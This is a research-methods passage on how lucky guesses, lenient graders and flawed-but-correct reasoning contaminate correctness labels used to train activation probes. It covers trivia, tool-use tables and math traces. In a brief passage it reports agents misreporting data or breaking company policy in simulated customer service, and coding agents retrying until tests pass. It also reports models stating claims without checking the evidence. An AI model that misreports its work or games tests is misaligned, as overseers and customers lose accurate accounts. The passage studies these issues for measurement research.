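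| One answer is right | 25% | 95% |
| The most common of five answers is right | 25% | 99.9% |
| At least one of five is right | 76% | over 99.9% |
| More than half of 30 are right | 0.1% | over 99.9% |
| All six are right | 0.02% | 74% |

Taking the most common answer removes careless errors but not lucky guesses, because each of the four options is equally likely to win a vote among blind guesses. Accepting one right answer out of five makes a blind guesser about three times as likely to be labelled correct. A threshold works well only if it is clearly above the chance rate. On two-option questions, for example, a blind guesser would get more than half of 30 attempts right 43% of the time.

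### How many answers are unstable

Few answers change when the prompt stays the same and the temperature is low. In *HACK*, Llama-3.1-8B answered each TriviaQA question six times, once greedily and five times at a temperature of 0.5. It was right every time on 66.0% of the questions, never right on 30.6%, and sometimes right on 3.4%. So at most 5% of its correct greedy answers were to questions it got wrong at least once when sampled, compared with about 14% on Natural Questions.

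The low temperature makes the model look more certain than it is. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1. If a model gives one single-word answer a probability of 80% and another 20%, these become 94% and 6%. Five samples would then all match the greedy answer 74% of the time, compared with 33% at a temperature of 1.

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), Orgad, Toker and colleagues sampled 30 answers per TriviaQA question at a temperature of 1. Besides refusals, they distinguished four patterns:

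- consistently correct, where at least half the answers are right;
- consistently incorrect, where at least half are the same wrong answer;
- two competing answers, where a right and a wrong answer each appear at least five times and about equally often;
- many answers, where the model gives more than ten different ones.

Lucky guesses are most likely in the "many answers" group, where the right answer may come up once among a dozen others. Orgad and colleagues trained probes to distinguish each pattern from the rest. Across four models, the AUROC was 0.84–0.90 for "many answers" but only 0.59–0.67 for "consistently incorrect". The activations therefore indicate scattered guessing clearly, and settled mistakes much less so.

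Sadeghi and Becker (2026) found in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* that settled mistakes are common. They asked three models 4,000 factual questions from PopQA and collected one greedy and five sampled answers to each. The models were also allowed to answer "I don't know", and did so on most questions. The table shows counts for two kinds of wrong greedy answer.

| Model | At least one sample was right | No sample was right, and at least four repeated the wrong answer |
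|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71 | 259 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 33 | 83 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 35 | 576 |

The first column is too low, because five samples often miss an answer that the model can produce. If the right answer has a 5% probability, all five samples miss it 77% of the time, and even at 15% they miss it 44% of the time. The second column probably mixes misconceptions with wrong guesses that the model repeats each time, and a model can repeat a lucky guess in the same way.

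### What several correct answers prove

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a model knows an answer after it has been right n times in a row. Suppose the model knows 60% of the answers (K = 0.6), never makes careless errors, and guesses blindly among four options otherwise (c = 0.25). If its guesses are independent, the probability is

K/(K + (1 − K)c^n).

After one correct answer this is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25), or 86%. After six it is over 99.9%.

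Suppose that on a fraction r of the questions it doesn't know, the model makes one guess and repeats it every time. The probability that all n answers to an unknown question are correct is then rc + (1 − r)c^n, instead of c^n. The table shows how this changes the result.

| Correct answers in a row | Guesses independent (r = 0) | Half repeated (r = 0.5) | All repeated (r = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 86% | 86% |
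| 2 | 96% | 91% | 86% |
| 3 | 99% | 92% | 86% |
| 6 | over 99.9% | 92% | 86% |

If the model repeats every guess, as it normally does under greedy decoding, six correct answers are no better evidence that it knows the answer than one. If it repeats half its guesses, no number of correct samples can raise the probability that it knows the answer above 92%. Keeping only the questions that the model always gets right would then reduce the contamination rate from 14% to 8%, with most of the reduction coming from the second sample.

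The calculation also assumes the same chance rate for every question. A model that can rule out two of the four options has a 50% chance on each independent guess, so it would be right all six times on 1.6% of such questions, compared with 0.02% for blind guessing.

### Varied wording and shuffled options

Changing the prompt between attempts can keep a model from guessing the same answer every time. Suppose a model picks option A whenever it doesn't know the answer to a four-option question. If researchers ask the question with the options in four different orders, putting the right answer in each position once, the model will be right exactly once. If they ask it four times in the original order, the model will be right every time or never.

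Shuffling the options doesn't help if the guess depends on their content. A model that always picks the most familiar name will pick it in any position, so if that name happens to be right, the model will be right in every order. Rewording the question may change such a guess, but a strong association can survive rewording. A model that infers from the sound of "Hungerford" that the town is in the United Kingdom will probably do so however the question is phrased.

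One example in *HACK* is hard to classify because the correct answer is also an obvious guess for an Arctic country. Llama answered that Greenland's national animal is the polar bear in all six attempts, but chose the Arctic fox when the prompt asked for truthful and meticulously accurate responses. *HACK* treats the second answer as a mistake about a fact stored in the model. Across three models and two question sets, 4–14% of the answers that had been right six times out of six became wrong under other prompts.

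Some of those answers were probably known. The researchers added a steering vector to the models' activations to see whether it would restore the right answer. On TriviaQA, it corrected 13–21% of these mistakes, but only 5–7% of the mistakes on questions the models had never got right. This suggests that a larger share of the answers in the first group were known, though not necessarily all of them.

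Cavalin, Sanctos and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation*, altered the options much more heavily. They shuffled them, replaced wrong options with "none of the above", and paired the right answer with one wrong option at a time. This produced 26 versions of each five-option question in MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. The table shows the percentage of questions a model got right in at least half, at least 80%, or all of the versions. The last two rows use ARC-Challenge, a set of harder school science questions.

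| Model and questions | Ordinary accuracy | At least 50% of versions | At least 80% | All versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, MedQA | 85% | 91% | 84% | 73% |
| MedLlama3, MedQA | 74% | 75% | 49% | 18% |
| Granite 3.0 8B, ARC-Challenge | 82% | 92% | 80% | 61% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ARC-Challenge | 72% | 84% | 53% | 7% |

GPT-4o and MedLlama3 are 11 points apart in ordinary accuracy, but 55 points apart when they must answer every version of a question correctly. The 50% threshold is too lenient because 16 of the 26 MedQA versions have only two or three options. A blind guesser would be right on a third of the versions on average, instead of a fifth, and would reach the threshold on about 5% of the questions.

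Cavalin and colleagues favour the strictest threshold, and calculate that a blind guesser would answer all ten five-option versions of a question correctly only once in ten million attempts. This calculation holds for independent guesses. A model that always picks the most familiar option could pass far more often, because the right answer is sometimes the most familiar one.

### Sampling costs and borderline questions

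The strictest threshold also discards many answers that the model has learned. If a model errs on 5% of versions, independently each time, it will get all 26 right on only 26% of the questions whose answers it has learned. MedLlama3's fall from 75% to 18% is therefore not, by itself, evidence that it was guessing. Its fall to 49% at the 80% threshold is stronger evidence of instability, because blind guessing would almost never reach that threshold and a 5% error rate would leave over 99% of the learned answers above it.

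*HACK* drops every question that a model gets right between one and five times out of six. Under the earlier assumptions plus a 5% rate of careless errors, the probability that the model knows the answer is 99% after five correct answers out of six, 58% after four, and 2% after three. Most of the questions with five correct answers would therefore be worth keeping. Researchers could also keep all the questions and use these probabilities as labels, as Kadavath and colleagues did with success rates.

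Dropping the borderline questions makes the dataset easier as well as cleaner. A probe may separate answers that are always right from answers that are always wrong, and still do poorly on questions where the model is unsure. If the test set was filtered the same way, the probe's AUROC won't reveal this.

Repeated sampling also takes more compute. Testing 1,273 MedQA questions in 26 versions requires about 33,000 answers per model, and long reasoning increases the compute for each answer. For training, it may be better to ask new questions, because each one provides a new activation as well as a new outcome, whereas another answer to an old question only makes one label more precise. If enough questions are available, asking 30,000 questions once each will usually give a better estimate of a linear probe's direction than asking 1,000 questions 30 times each. Forward correction can then account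 for the chance rate.

Repeated sampling is more useful when questions are scarce, as they were for Lugoloobi and colleagues, who had only 640 competition problems for training. It is also useful for the test set, where researchers can use a few hundred reliable labels to tell whether a probe detects knowledge or merely predicts outcomes. In mathematics, they can also resample from partway through a solution to see where the chance of success changes.

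### Probes that learn stability instead of correctness

Choosing examples by consistency can teach a probe to detect consistency. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, found that existing hallucination detectors already tend to do this. They gave 16 models many versions of each multiple-choice question, mostly made by shuffling the options or the worked examples in the prompt. On Med-HALT, a medical benchmark, Llama2-13B-Chat and Llama3-8B-Instruct were both about 35% accurate, but the first changed its answer at least once on about 60% of the questions and the second on 31%.

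Ganesh and colleagues then tested four detection scores on three benchmarks. Two of the scores, perplexity and entropy, measure how uncertain the model's output is. For each model, they compared the average scores of correct and incorrect answers, then those of consistent and inconsistent answers. An answer counted as consistent if two random versions of the question had at least an 80% chance of producing the same choice.

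Across the 16 models, the scores differed significantly between consistent and inconsistent answers in 11 of the 12 combinations of score and benchmark, but between correct and incorrect answers in only six. On TruthfulQA, which is designed around common misconceptions, none of the four scores differed significantly between correct and incorrect answers. The results show that a score can closely track consistency while providing little information about correctness. However, significance tests on averages don't measure how well a detector works on individual answers, and none of the four scores is a trained probe.

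A trained probe could use the same shortcut. Suppose the positive examples are answers that a model always gets right, and the negative examples are the PopQA errors for which none of the six answers was right, excluding errors that exactly three samples repeated. For Qwen, 83 of these errors were stable and 123 were not. A probe that detected only stability would rank every unstable error below the correct answers and do no better than chance on the stable errors, but its AUROC would still be 0.80. For Llama, which had more stable errors, it would be 0.70.

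Probes can learn more than how stable an answer is. Orgad and colleagues used a probe trained on ordinary outcome labels to choose among 30 answers to the same question. On questions that Mistral-7B-Instruct mostly got wrong, choosing the answer with the highest probe score raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points in some cases. A probe that favoured the model's most stable answer would have kept choosing wrong answers to these questions.

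*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) provides weaker evidence in the same direction. The researchers trained probes on Gemma 3 27B's activation at the line break after its answer. Among wrong answers that the model changed on a second attempt, a probe predicted which changes would succeed with an AUROC of 0.61. The model's stated confidence and output probabilities together did no better than chance. Kumaran and colleagues used only greedy answers, so they could not check how much of this signal reflected stability.

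Researchers can check for the shortcut by testing a probe only on questions that the model always answers the same way, to see whether the probe separates the right answers from the wrong ones. Both groups are equally stable, so a probe that scores well on the full dataset but close to 0.5 on this test has learned to detect whether the model's answer is stable, not whether it is right.

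## Written conclusions and tool use: two experiments that counted false successes

A model that must write a conclusion in its own words will rarely guess it correctly, but a crude grader may accept a wrong one. A model with tools can be right by luck if it answers without looking up a fact it needed. One experiment from 2026 counted false successes of the first kind, and another from the same year counted the second.

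### Conclusions graded by keywords

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked language models to write conclusions. They first graded the answers by keyword overlap, which accepts an answer if it contains enough of the expected words. Two other language models then judged the answers independently and agreed with each other 99–100% of the time. The share of answers graded strictly correct fell from 15.7% under keyword overlap to 5.5% under the model judges.

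Villuri and colleagues don't report whether every answer the judges accepted also passed the keyword test. Out of 1,000 answers, the keyword test would accept 157 and the judges 55. If all 55 are among the 157, the other 102 are false positives, or 65% of the answers the test labels correct. If 10 of the 55 failed the keyword test, there are 112 false positives, or 71%. So 65% is the minimum, provided the judges are right. Their agreement doesn't prove they are right, because two language models can make the same mistake.

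The researchers compared probes on the models' activations with a baseline that used only ten features of the visible answer, such as its length, format and completeness. The table gives the AUROCs. The same judges produced the lenient labels by applying a looser standard.

| Labels | Probe | Text baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 0.856 | 0.870 |
| Judges, strict (4-billion-parameter model) | 0.818 | 0.947 |
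| Judges, lenient (same model) | 0.837 | 0.970 |

Combining the two sets of features gave no improvement. The models mostly failed by writing fragments and half-finished conclusions, which are visible in the text without reading activations. Better labels therefore didn't help the probe catch up with the text baseline, whose lead grew. Even before the model started its answer, four measures of difficulty, including the number of premises and prompt length, predicted success better than any probe did.

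### Why surface errors create a signal

Lucky guesses pull a measured AUROC towards 0.5, as the formula for random contamination shows. Keyword errors can push it up.

Suppose a model writes 100 long answers and 100 short ones, all of them wrong. Long answers contain more words, so the keyword test accepts 40 of them and only 10 of the short ones. The "correct" class is then 80% long answers and the "wrong" class 40%. A probe that detects only length would have an AUROC of 0.70, even though none of the answers are correct. If the keyword test had accepted 25 answers of each length at random, the same probe would score 0.5.

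Testing on new topics doesn't expose the problem, because the same grader makes the same kind of mistake on them. Villuri and colleagues found that the false signal persisted in their transfer tests.

If at least 65% of the "correct" class was wrong, and those answers had the same activations as other wrong answers, even a perfect probe could score at most 0.675 on the keyword labels. To score 0.856, the probe must have ranked the false positives above the answers that failed the keyword test at least 78% of the time. This calculation assumes that the 15.7% and the 0.856 describe the same set of answers, which the paper doesn't make clear.

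Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) prove the general result in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*. If a grader's errors are unrelated to the detectors' scores except through the true label, they normally don't change the detectors' ranking, given enough data. If something affects both the errors and the scores, the AUROC can rise or fall, by a different amount for each detector. In their experiments, answer length was competitive with purpose-built measures of uncertainty when the grader counted overlapping words, but came last when a language model did the grading.

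The effect can be large even for detectors that never train on the labels. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested a detector based on the probabilities of the model's own words. For a Mistral model on Natural Questions, the detector's score fell from 0.852 to 0.584 when the labels came from a language model judge instead of word overlap. For a Llama model on TriviaQA, the same change raised the score from 0.733 to 0.789.

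In *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) recommend calculating the AUROC separately with several judges and averaging the results. Averaging reduces the effect of any one judge's quirks, but not of a bias that all the judges share.

### A task where the candidate gives nothing away

Villuri and colleagues then stopped asking the model to write conclusions. Instead, they gave it a conclusion and asked it to answer YES or NO to whether the conclusion followed from the premises. The label records whether that conclusion is valid, so neither a grader nor a lucky guess can affect it.

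The wording of a conclusion can still reveal whether it is false. The researchers made most of the false conclusions by changing a single detail, often by reversing a claim, and some of these probably sounded odd. A probe on a 0.6-billion-parameter model had an AUROC of 0.962 when the model was given the premises, and still reached 0.817 when it was given only the conclusion.

Their maze task removes this clue. An ant starts at the origin of a grid and follows instructions such as "move 3 units left; move 2 units up". The candidate answer gives its final position, here (−3, 2). To make false candidates, the researchers shuffled the true endpoints among paths with the same number of steps, so that every path got another path's endpoint. True and false candidates therefore contain the same positions equally often, and a probe given only the candidate scored exactly 0.500.

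On paths of two or three steps, the probe on the full problem scored 0.704, while the difference between the model's own scores for YES and NO gave only 0.587. The position alone is uninformative, so the probe must have used information about how the position relates to the moves. On paths of four to six steps, the two figures were 0.581 and 0.538, which suggests that the model could barely follow the path.

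The model answered YES to every maze. It was right half the time only because half the candidates were true, and outcome labels would have counted all of those correct answers as successes.

### Paired hidden worlds

Bronder (2026), in *Why Didn't It Check?*, also used a task where the same response could be right or wrong, but the model could look up the missing fact. The experiment gave Qwen3-32B small tables with one value missing. In one example, a candidate qualifies only if all three fields are YES, and the model must name the only candidate who qualifies or answer "not established". Lucas has three YESes. Emma has two, and her third value is missing. The prompt explains that a missing value is unknown, not false, and allows one tool call to look it up. The model named Lucas without making the call.

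Each prompt has two possible completions, or hidden worlds. If Emma's missing value is NO, only Lucas qualifies and the answer is right. If it is YES, both qualify and the answer is wrong. The model gets the same prompt in both worlds.

To detect such answers, a program tries every possible value for the missing field. If different values lead to different correct answers and the model still names a candidate, its claim is unsupported. The program never uses the hidden value, so it treats lucky and unlucky claims alike.

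The first test of this rule used 64 cases in which the missing value mattered.

| What the model did | Cases | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtained the missing value | 41 | 41 | 0 |
| Answered "not established" | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Made an unsupported claim | 21 | 11 | 10 |

Of the 54 right answers, 11 were lucky, a contamination rate of 20%. Bronder used only the model's text and tool calls, not its activations, so the effect on a probe has to be calculated. The usual assumption that lucky guesses look like wrong answers is safer here than in most cases, because nothing the model saw could distinguish the two. Under this assumption, a probe that perfectly separated supported answers from unsupported ones would have an AUROC of 0.90 on outcome labels.

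The program then requested the missing value for all 21 unsupported claims and gave it to the model. The model corrected all 10 wrong answers and kept all 11 lucky ones, which were now supported by evidence. Correct answers rose from 54 to 64 out of 64, and supported answers from 43 to 64. Intervening only on the wrong answers would have required knowing the hidden values in advance.

The extra turn of conversation might have prompted the model to reconsider, whatever the evidence said. Bronder tested this in a larger experiment, in which 33 of 512 responses made unsupported claims. Each of the 33 conversations continued in three ways from the same point:

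- with a value that contradicted the claim, the model withdrew all 33;
- with a value that supported it, the model kept all 33;
- with a reply of the same length that supplied no value, the model again kept all 33.

The content of the evidence therefore made the difference, at least in these artificial tasks. On the same 512 cases, Gemma 4 called the tool every time and made no unsupported claims.

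### How often luck occurs without pairing

The 21 unsupported claims split almost evenly, with 11 lucky and 10 wrong, because Bronder chose the hidden values so that such a claim would be right in one world and wrong in the other. In a real database, most missing values might favour the model's answer. If 90% did, about 19 of the 21 claims would be right, and the contamination rate would be 31%. If only 10% did, the rate would be about 4%.

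The counts of unsupported claims also don't measure how often a model makes them in ordinary use. The same model made them in 33% of cases in the first experiment and 6% in the larger one. In the larger experiment, 31 prompts led to at least one unsupported claim, but 29 of those did so in only one of two attempts.

Zhang, Chundur and colleagues (2026), in *Same Simulation, Different Evidence*, studied naturally occurring luck in tool use. They gave models a geochemistry simulator and 158 four-option questions about its output. They then re-ran all 11,007 simulations the models had requested and checked whether the right value had been in view each time a model answered. They call a correct answer given without that value "unsupported", and attribute such answers to guessing and to picking the nearest option.

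With the simulator's report pasted into its context, GPT-5.1 answered 104 questions correctly. Of all the questions, 137 were numerical and the other 21 asked for a comparison, a name or a count. The published rates imply that the model had the right value in view for 67 of its correct numerical answers. Depending on how many of the other 21 questions it got right, it gave another 16 to 37 correct numerical answers (19–36% of them) without the right value in view. Some of these involved partial knowledge, because a model needs a rough value to choose the nearest option.

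Broader definitions of false success give a wider range of rates. *AgentLens* (2026) classed 0.5–23.2% of successful coding runs as "Lucky", depending on the model. In these runs, the agent's patch passed the tests but its process was poor, for example because it repeated similar attempts until one succeeded. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, found that 27–78% of reported successes in simulated customer service involved a violation, such as breaking company policy or misreporting data. An agent can break a rule while knowing what the customer needs, so these percentages are not contamination rates for a knowledge probe.

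### Labelling activations by support

Existing activation datasets for tool use still take their labels from outcomes. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) made models answer each task once without tools, and labelled the tool unnecessary if the answer was right. Their probes predicted this label with AUROCs of 0.89–0.96. In one kind of task, the model must say whether two meetings overlap. A model that can't work this out still has a good chance of guessing correctly, and the tool is then labelled unnecessary.

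Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) required ten correct answers out of ten in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, but this threshold still lets in lucky guesses that the model repeats.

Paired worlds would avoid both problems. Researchers could build a dataset as follows:

1. Give the model a table with a missing value, and record its activation at the end of its final claim.
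2. Calculate the correct answer for every value the missing field could have.
3. Label the claim "supported" if it is correct for all of them, and "unsupported" if it is correct for only some. Leave out claims that are wrong for all of them.

If the model names Lucas without looking up Emma's value, outcome labelling marks the same activation "correct" in one world and "wrong" in the other, while support labelling marks it "unsupported" in both.

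The probe might still learn to detect the marker for a missing value instead of the lack of support. To prevent this, some tables should have a missing value that can't change the answer, so that the marker appears in both classes. For example, if Emma already has a NO in another field, Lucas is the only one who qualifies, whatever her missing value is.

Bronder's replays offer even closer comparisons. The supporting reply and the uninformative one differ by a single character, and the model names the same candidate after both. But the uninformative reply always used the letter U, so a probe could simply detect that letter. Researchers would need to vary the code for the uninformative reply between prompts, as Bronder did for the codes that carried real values. They should also compare the probe with a text baseline like the one Villuri and colleagues used.

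In these tables, the model can know a value only if it has seen evidence for it, because the values are invented and can't have been memorised. On real tasks, a model may know the answer without having looked it up. *EVIDENT* (Nam, Cho and colleagues, 2026) handles this by scoring web agents separately on whether they completed the task, whether they saw the necessary evidence, and whether that evidence supports what they said. Human annotators listed the evidence each of the 220 tasks required, and a language model checked for it in the agents' screenshots.

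That model agreed with human judgements on 91% of 126 sampled runs, and most of the disagreements concerned evidence in visual tasks. A program can check exactly whether the evidence supports an answer in Bronder's tables, but on the web this takes a judge. If the judge's mistakes correlate with the length or wording of an answer, they could create a false probe signal, as the keyword labels did.

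## Mathematical reasoning: right answers from faulty steps

A blind guess rarely solves a mathematics problem without multiple-choice options. In AIME, an American high-school competition, every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a blind guess is right one time in a thousand. But a language model can make a mistake partway through a solution and still reach the right answer. Many probes for reasoning models are trained on whole traces (all the reasoning a model writes in one attempt), labelled by the final answer. This marks flawed solutions with right answers as correct, which is accurate if the probe is meant to predict whether the answer is right, but wrong if it is meant to detect sound reasoning.

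### How flawed reasoning reaches the right answer

*Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied a 4-billion-parameter model trained with rewards only for correct final answers. Four annotators examined its correct answers and sorted the flaws they found into six kinds.

| Flaw | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked condition | Dividing by x without ruling out zero, when x turns out to be 2 | 34 |
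| Numerical coincidence | Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
| Overgeneralisation | Testing n = 1, 2 and 3, then declaring the rule true for every n | 21 |
| Miracle step | Writing the right value after a muddled derivation that doesn't lead to it | 21 |
| Unproved assumption | Treating a triangle as equilateral, when the largest possible one is | 18 |
| Harmless error | Finding x = −5 instead of 5, when the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

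These flaws involve different amounts of luck. Cancelling digits gives the right result for very few fractions, while dividing by x without checking for zero usually still gives the right result.

Miracle steps may come from memory rather than luck. Mang and colleagues made the model answer without reasoning and collected its 64 most likely answers. The right answer was among them for 83% of the problems where the solution had a miracle step, compared with 63% where it had another flaw. They think the model had probably memorised some answers during training, though they can't rule out other explanations. If the model did remember the answer, the label "knows the answer" is true even though the written derivation is invalid.

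### How often it happens

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured in *ProcessBench* how often models of that time reached right answers through faulty steps. They collected 3,400 solutions from 12 open models, half with right answers and half with wrong ones, and asked experts with doctoral-level training to find the first faulty step, if any, in each. The table shows the results for the solutions with right answers. The last column gives the calculated highest AUROC that a perfect detector of sound reasoning could reach on final-answer labels if flawed solutions with right answers had the same activations as solutions with wrong answers.

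| Dataset | Right answers checked | Share with a faulty step | Highest possible AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school problems) | 200 | 3.5% | 0.98 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 500 | 18.8% | 0.91 |
| OlympiadBench | 500 | 32.2% | 0.84 |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad problems) | 500 | 51.8% | 0.74 |

The assumption behind the last column is less likely to hold here than for blind guesses. A solution with one unchecked condition may resemble a sound solution more than a failed one, in which case the loss of AUROC would be smaller.

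The share of right answers that come from faulty reasoning rises steeply with difficulty. This can happen even if faulty reasoning is no more likely to reach the right answer on hard problems than on easy ones. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses α for the probability that sound reasoning gives the right answer and β for the probability that faulty reasoning does. If a fraction R of the traces is sound, accuracy is Rα + (1 − R)β. This is the correction for guessing again, with β as the chance rate. Suppose α is 1 and β is always 0.2. The share of right answers that come from faulty reasoning is then 2% when 90% of the traces are sound and 44% when 20% are.

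Wen and colleagues also propose a stricter score, CoT-Pass@K, which counts a problem as solved only if at least one of K attempts has both a right answer and sound reasoning. Mang and colleagues applied the same idea to their 4-billion-parameter model on AIME problems. In 1,024 attempts, the model found the right answer to about 58% of the problems, but only 27% of the problems had a right answer with reasoning that a model judge accepted. Labelling a problem "solved" after any right answer is therefore especially risky when there are many attempts.

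Other measurements depend heavily on what counts as a flaw. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports flawed reasoning behind 44–63% of right answers on GSM8K, where Zheng and colleagues found 3.5%. The difference probably comes from the method, because Zheng and colleagues tested models of widely varying sizes and none had a notably higher rate than the others. The 2026 paper counts every trace with an automatic quality score below 0.8 as flawed, while Zheng and colleagues required three experts to agree on a result.

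*Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also used human annotators, who could ignore minor slips that didn't affect the answer. The share of flawed solutions still rose with problem difficulty, and it also depended on the type of model. On AIME, a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model had a lower share than a 70-billion-parameter general model, which more often skipped steps or made logical errors.

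Stronger models also reach right answers through faulty reasoning. Mang and colleagues chose 32 questions that their small model had answered correctly at least once, but never by sound reasoning. GPT-5 reasoned faultily in 4 of its 29 right answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 8 of 27, Claude Sonnet 4 in 11 of 26 and o4-mini in 12 of 25. These rates would be too high for ordinary problems, because the questions were chosen for being easy to get right by bad reasoning.

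### Three ways to fail

These studies measured labels but did not test probes. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* tests what a probe learns from final-answer labels, though it examines wrong answers instead of right ones. Two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, each attempted 35,854 problems, nearly all of them four times, which produced 144,000 traces per model. The larger model got 17% of its traces wrong.

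The researchers then used rollouts, which are new continuations that the model writes from a partial trace. They took each wrong trace at its start and at roughly every second step, and had the model continue from there 8 or 16 times. The rollout rate is the fraction of these continuations that end with the right answer. A partial trace counts as recoverable if the rate is above 10% at that point or any later one. This gives three failure types:

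- In a **capability gap**, the trace is not recoverable even from the start.
- In a **trace lost at one step**, the model could still have succeeded until a particular step, such as a sign error, after which it almost never does.
- In a **near miss**, the trace is recoverable at every point checked, but the answer is still wrong.

The main probe is a small neural network that reads activations from two layers at each step. Every step of a trace gets the same label as the trace's final answer. A wrong trace counts as missed if, at the last step, the probe gives it at least a 50% probability of being right.

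| Failure type | Share of wrong traces (8B) | Missed (8B) | Missed (4B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | 53% | 80% | 72% |
| Lost at one step | 38% | 81% | 71% |
| Near miss | 9% | 47% | 49% |

For the 8B model, the probe's AUROC was 0.81. A text baseline with eleven features, such as the number of sentences and how often the model checked its work, reached 0.77. The lead is real but smaller than the 0.05 minimum the researchers had set in advance.

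The miss rates are high partly because of the 50% cut-off. Five out of six traces are right, so a well-calibrated probe seldom gives any trace a lower chance than that of being right. The difference between failure types is more informative. After the researchers adjusted for length, difficulty, answer position and initial chance of success, the probe was still 12 percentage points more likely to miss a trace lost at one step than a near miss. For the 4B model, the difference was only 4 points.

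### Near misses and lucky successes

In a near miss, the opposite of a lucky guess, the model had a fair chance of succeeding but failed, so the label "wrong" understates its ability. A lucky success would be a correct trace on a problem where most other attempts fail. The paper doesn't count these because it assigns types only to incorrect traces.

The wrong traces give a rough estimate of how many correct traces were lucky. About 15,900 of the 4B model's wrong traces were capability gaps, which by definition are on problems the model solves at most 10% of the time. If it solves them all at that maximum rate, it succeeds once for every nine failures. That would make about 1,800 lucky successes, or 1.5% of the 115,000 correct traces.

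However, many problems in this dataset have a yes-or-no or single-letter answer rather than an open-ended number, and these account for 47% of the 4B model's wrong traces. If all of these traces were failed guesses between two options, they would imply about 13,500 lucky successes, or 12% of the correct class. The true figure is probably much lower, because some of the traces are grading errors and others are mistakes the model made without guessing. Rollouts would not reveal the guesses, because a model that picks yes or no at random succeeds in half of its rollouts, which would make its failed guesses look like near misses.

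The researchers trained a second probe using rollout rates instead of final labels for the wrong traces. This probe reversed the ranking of two failure types. The original probe scored a randomly chosen trace lost at one step above a randomly chosen near miss 76% of the time, but the second probe did so only 40% of the time. The change in labels may not be the only reason for the reversal, because the probes also differed in which steps they could use together, how they weighted those steps and how long they were trained.

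The new labels are also one-sided, because they correct for unlucky errors but not for lucky successes. Only wrong traces received rollout rates, while correct traces kept a label of 1 at every step. If a model's chance of solving a problem stayed at 50% throughout, its correct traces would be labelled 1 and its wrong ones about 0.5, for an average of 0.75 instead of 0.5.

Grading errors mattered less. Regrading right answers that had been marked wrong, such as "true" where the key had "yes", changed the miss rates by less than two percentage points and the AUROC by at most 0.004. The grader had also marked about 3,000 of the 8B model's answers wrong because it couldn't parse them. Even with these removed, the probe's miss rate was still lowest for near misses.

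### Recognising hard questions or telling answers apart

A probe can predict whether a final answer is correct without detecting any mistake, by recognising hard problems. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports that activations from the first step alone gave an AUROC of 0.787, 98% of the full-trace value, and interprets this as early awareness that the reasoning will fail. Problem difficulty could also explain much of this result, because the first step already shows what kind of problem the model is solving.

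Kirin tested these explanations on a looped model, which runs the same layers several times for each token. Across-question scoring compares right and wrong answers from the whole dataset, so a probe can score well by detecting which questions are hard. Within-question scoring, which Gekhman and colleagues also used, compares a right and a wrong answer to the same question, so detecting difficulty doesn't help.

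The test used logic puzzles whose answer is True, False or Unknown. The probe used the activations for the first 48 tokens of reasoning, and Kirin excluded responses that stated an answer within those tokens. The baseline used facts about the question, such as the length of its proof, and the probabilities of these 48 tokens.

| Scoring | Baseline | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Across questions (AUROC) | 0.68 | 0.68 |
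| Within questions (share of pairs ranked correctly) | 52% | 74% |

Adding the activations to the baseline raised the across-question AUROC to 0.73, an increase small enough to be due to chance. Within questions, the probe did clearly better than the baseline, although that comparison used only 73 pairs.

The probe may not have detected faulty reasoning itself. In 78% of a larger set of 237 pairs, the wrong response stated its answer sooner than the right one. The probe ranked 76% of those pairs correctly, but only 52% of the rest. A simple classifier that used the words of the same 48 tokens did about as well as the probe. On GSM8K, the probe ranked 53% of 253 pairs correctly, which is indistinguishable from chance.

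In an earlier version of the experiment, on GSM8K, Kirin cut off each response where the right number first appeared, so the position of the cut depended on the label and could leak it to the probe. The 224-token limit also distorted the labels. Only 61% of the answers counted as correct under that limit, compared with 94% of the readable answers at 448 tokens.

Within-question scoring controls for difficulty, but it can greatly increase the share of lucky guesses among the right answers. It uses only questions that the model answers both rightly and wrongly, and this happens more often when the model guesses than when it knows the answer. Suppose a model can solve 80% of the puzzles, with a 5% error rate on those, and guesses among the three options on the rest. Lucky guesses then make up 8% of right answers. But if the model answers each puzzle four times, about half of the puzzles with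 mixed results are ones it can't solve. Any pair of right and wrong answers to one of these puzzles consists of two guesses, which no probe of sound reasoning could tell apart. A score of 74% may therefore understate how well a probe works on the other pairs.

### What rollouts remove and what they cost

Rollouts estimate a success rate at each point in a trace, whereas repeated sampling estimates one for the whole answer. Using many attempts removes much of the luck of a single attempt, but it doesn't expose a faulty method that keeps giving the right answer. A model that always cancels the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4 would have a rollout success rate of 100%, because a rollout counts as a success whenever the final answer is right.

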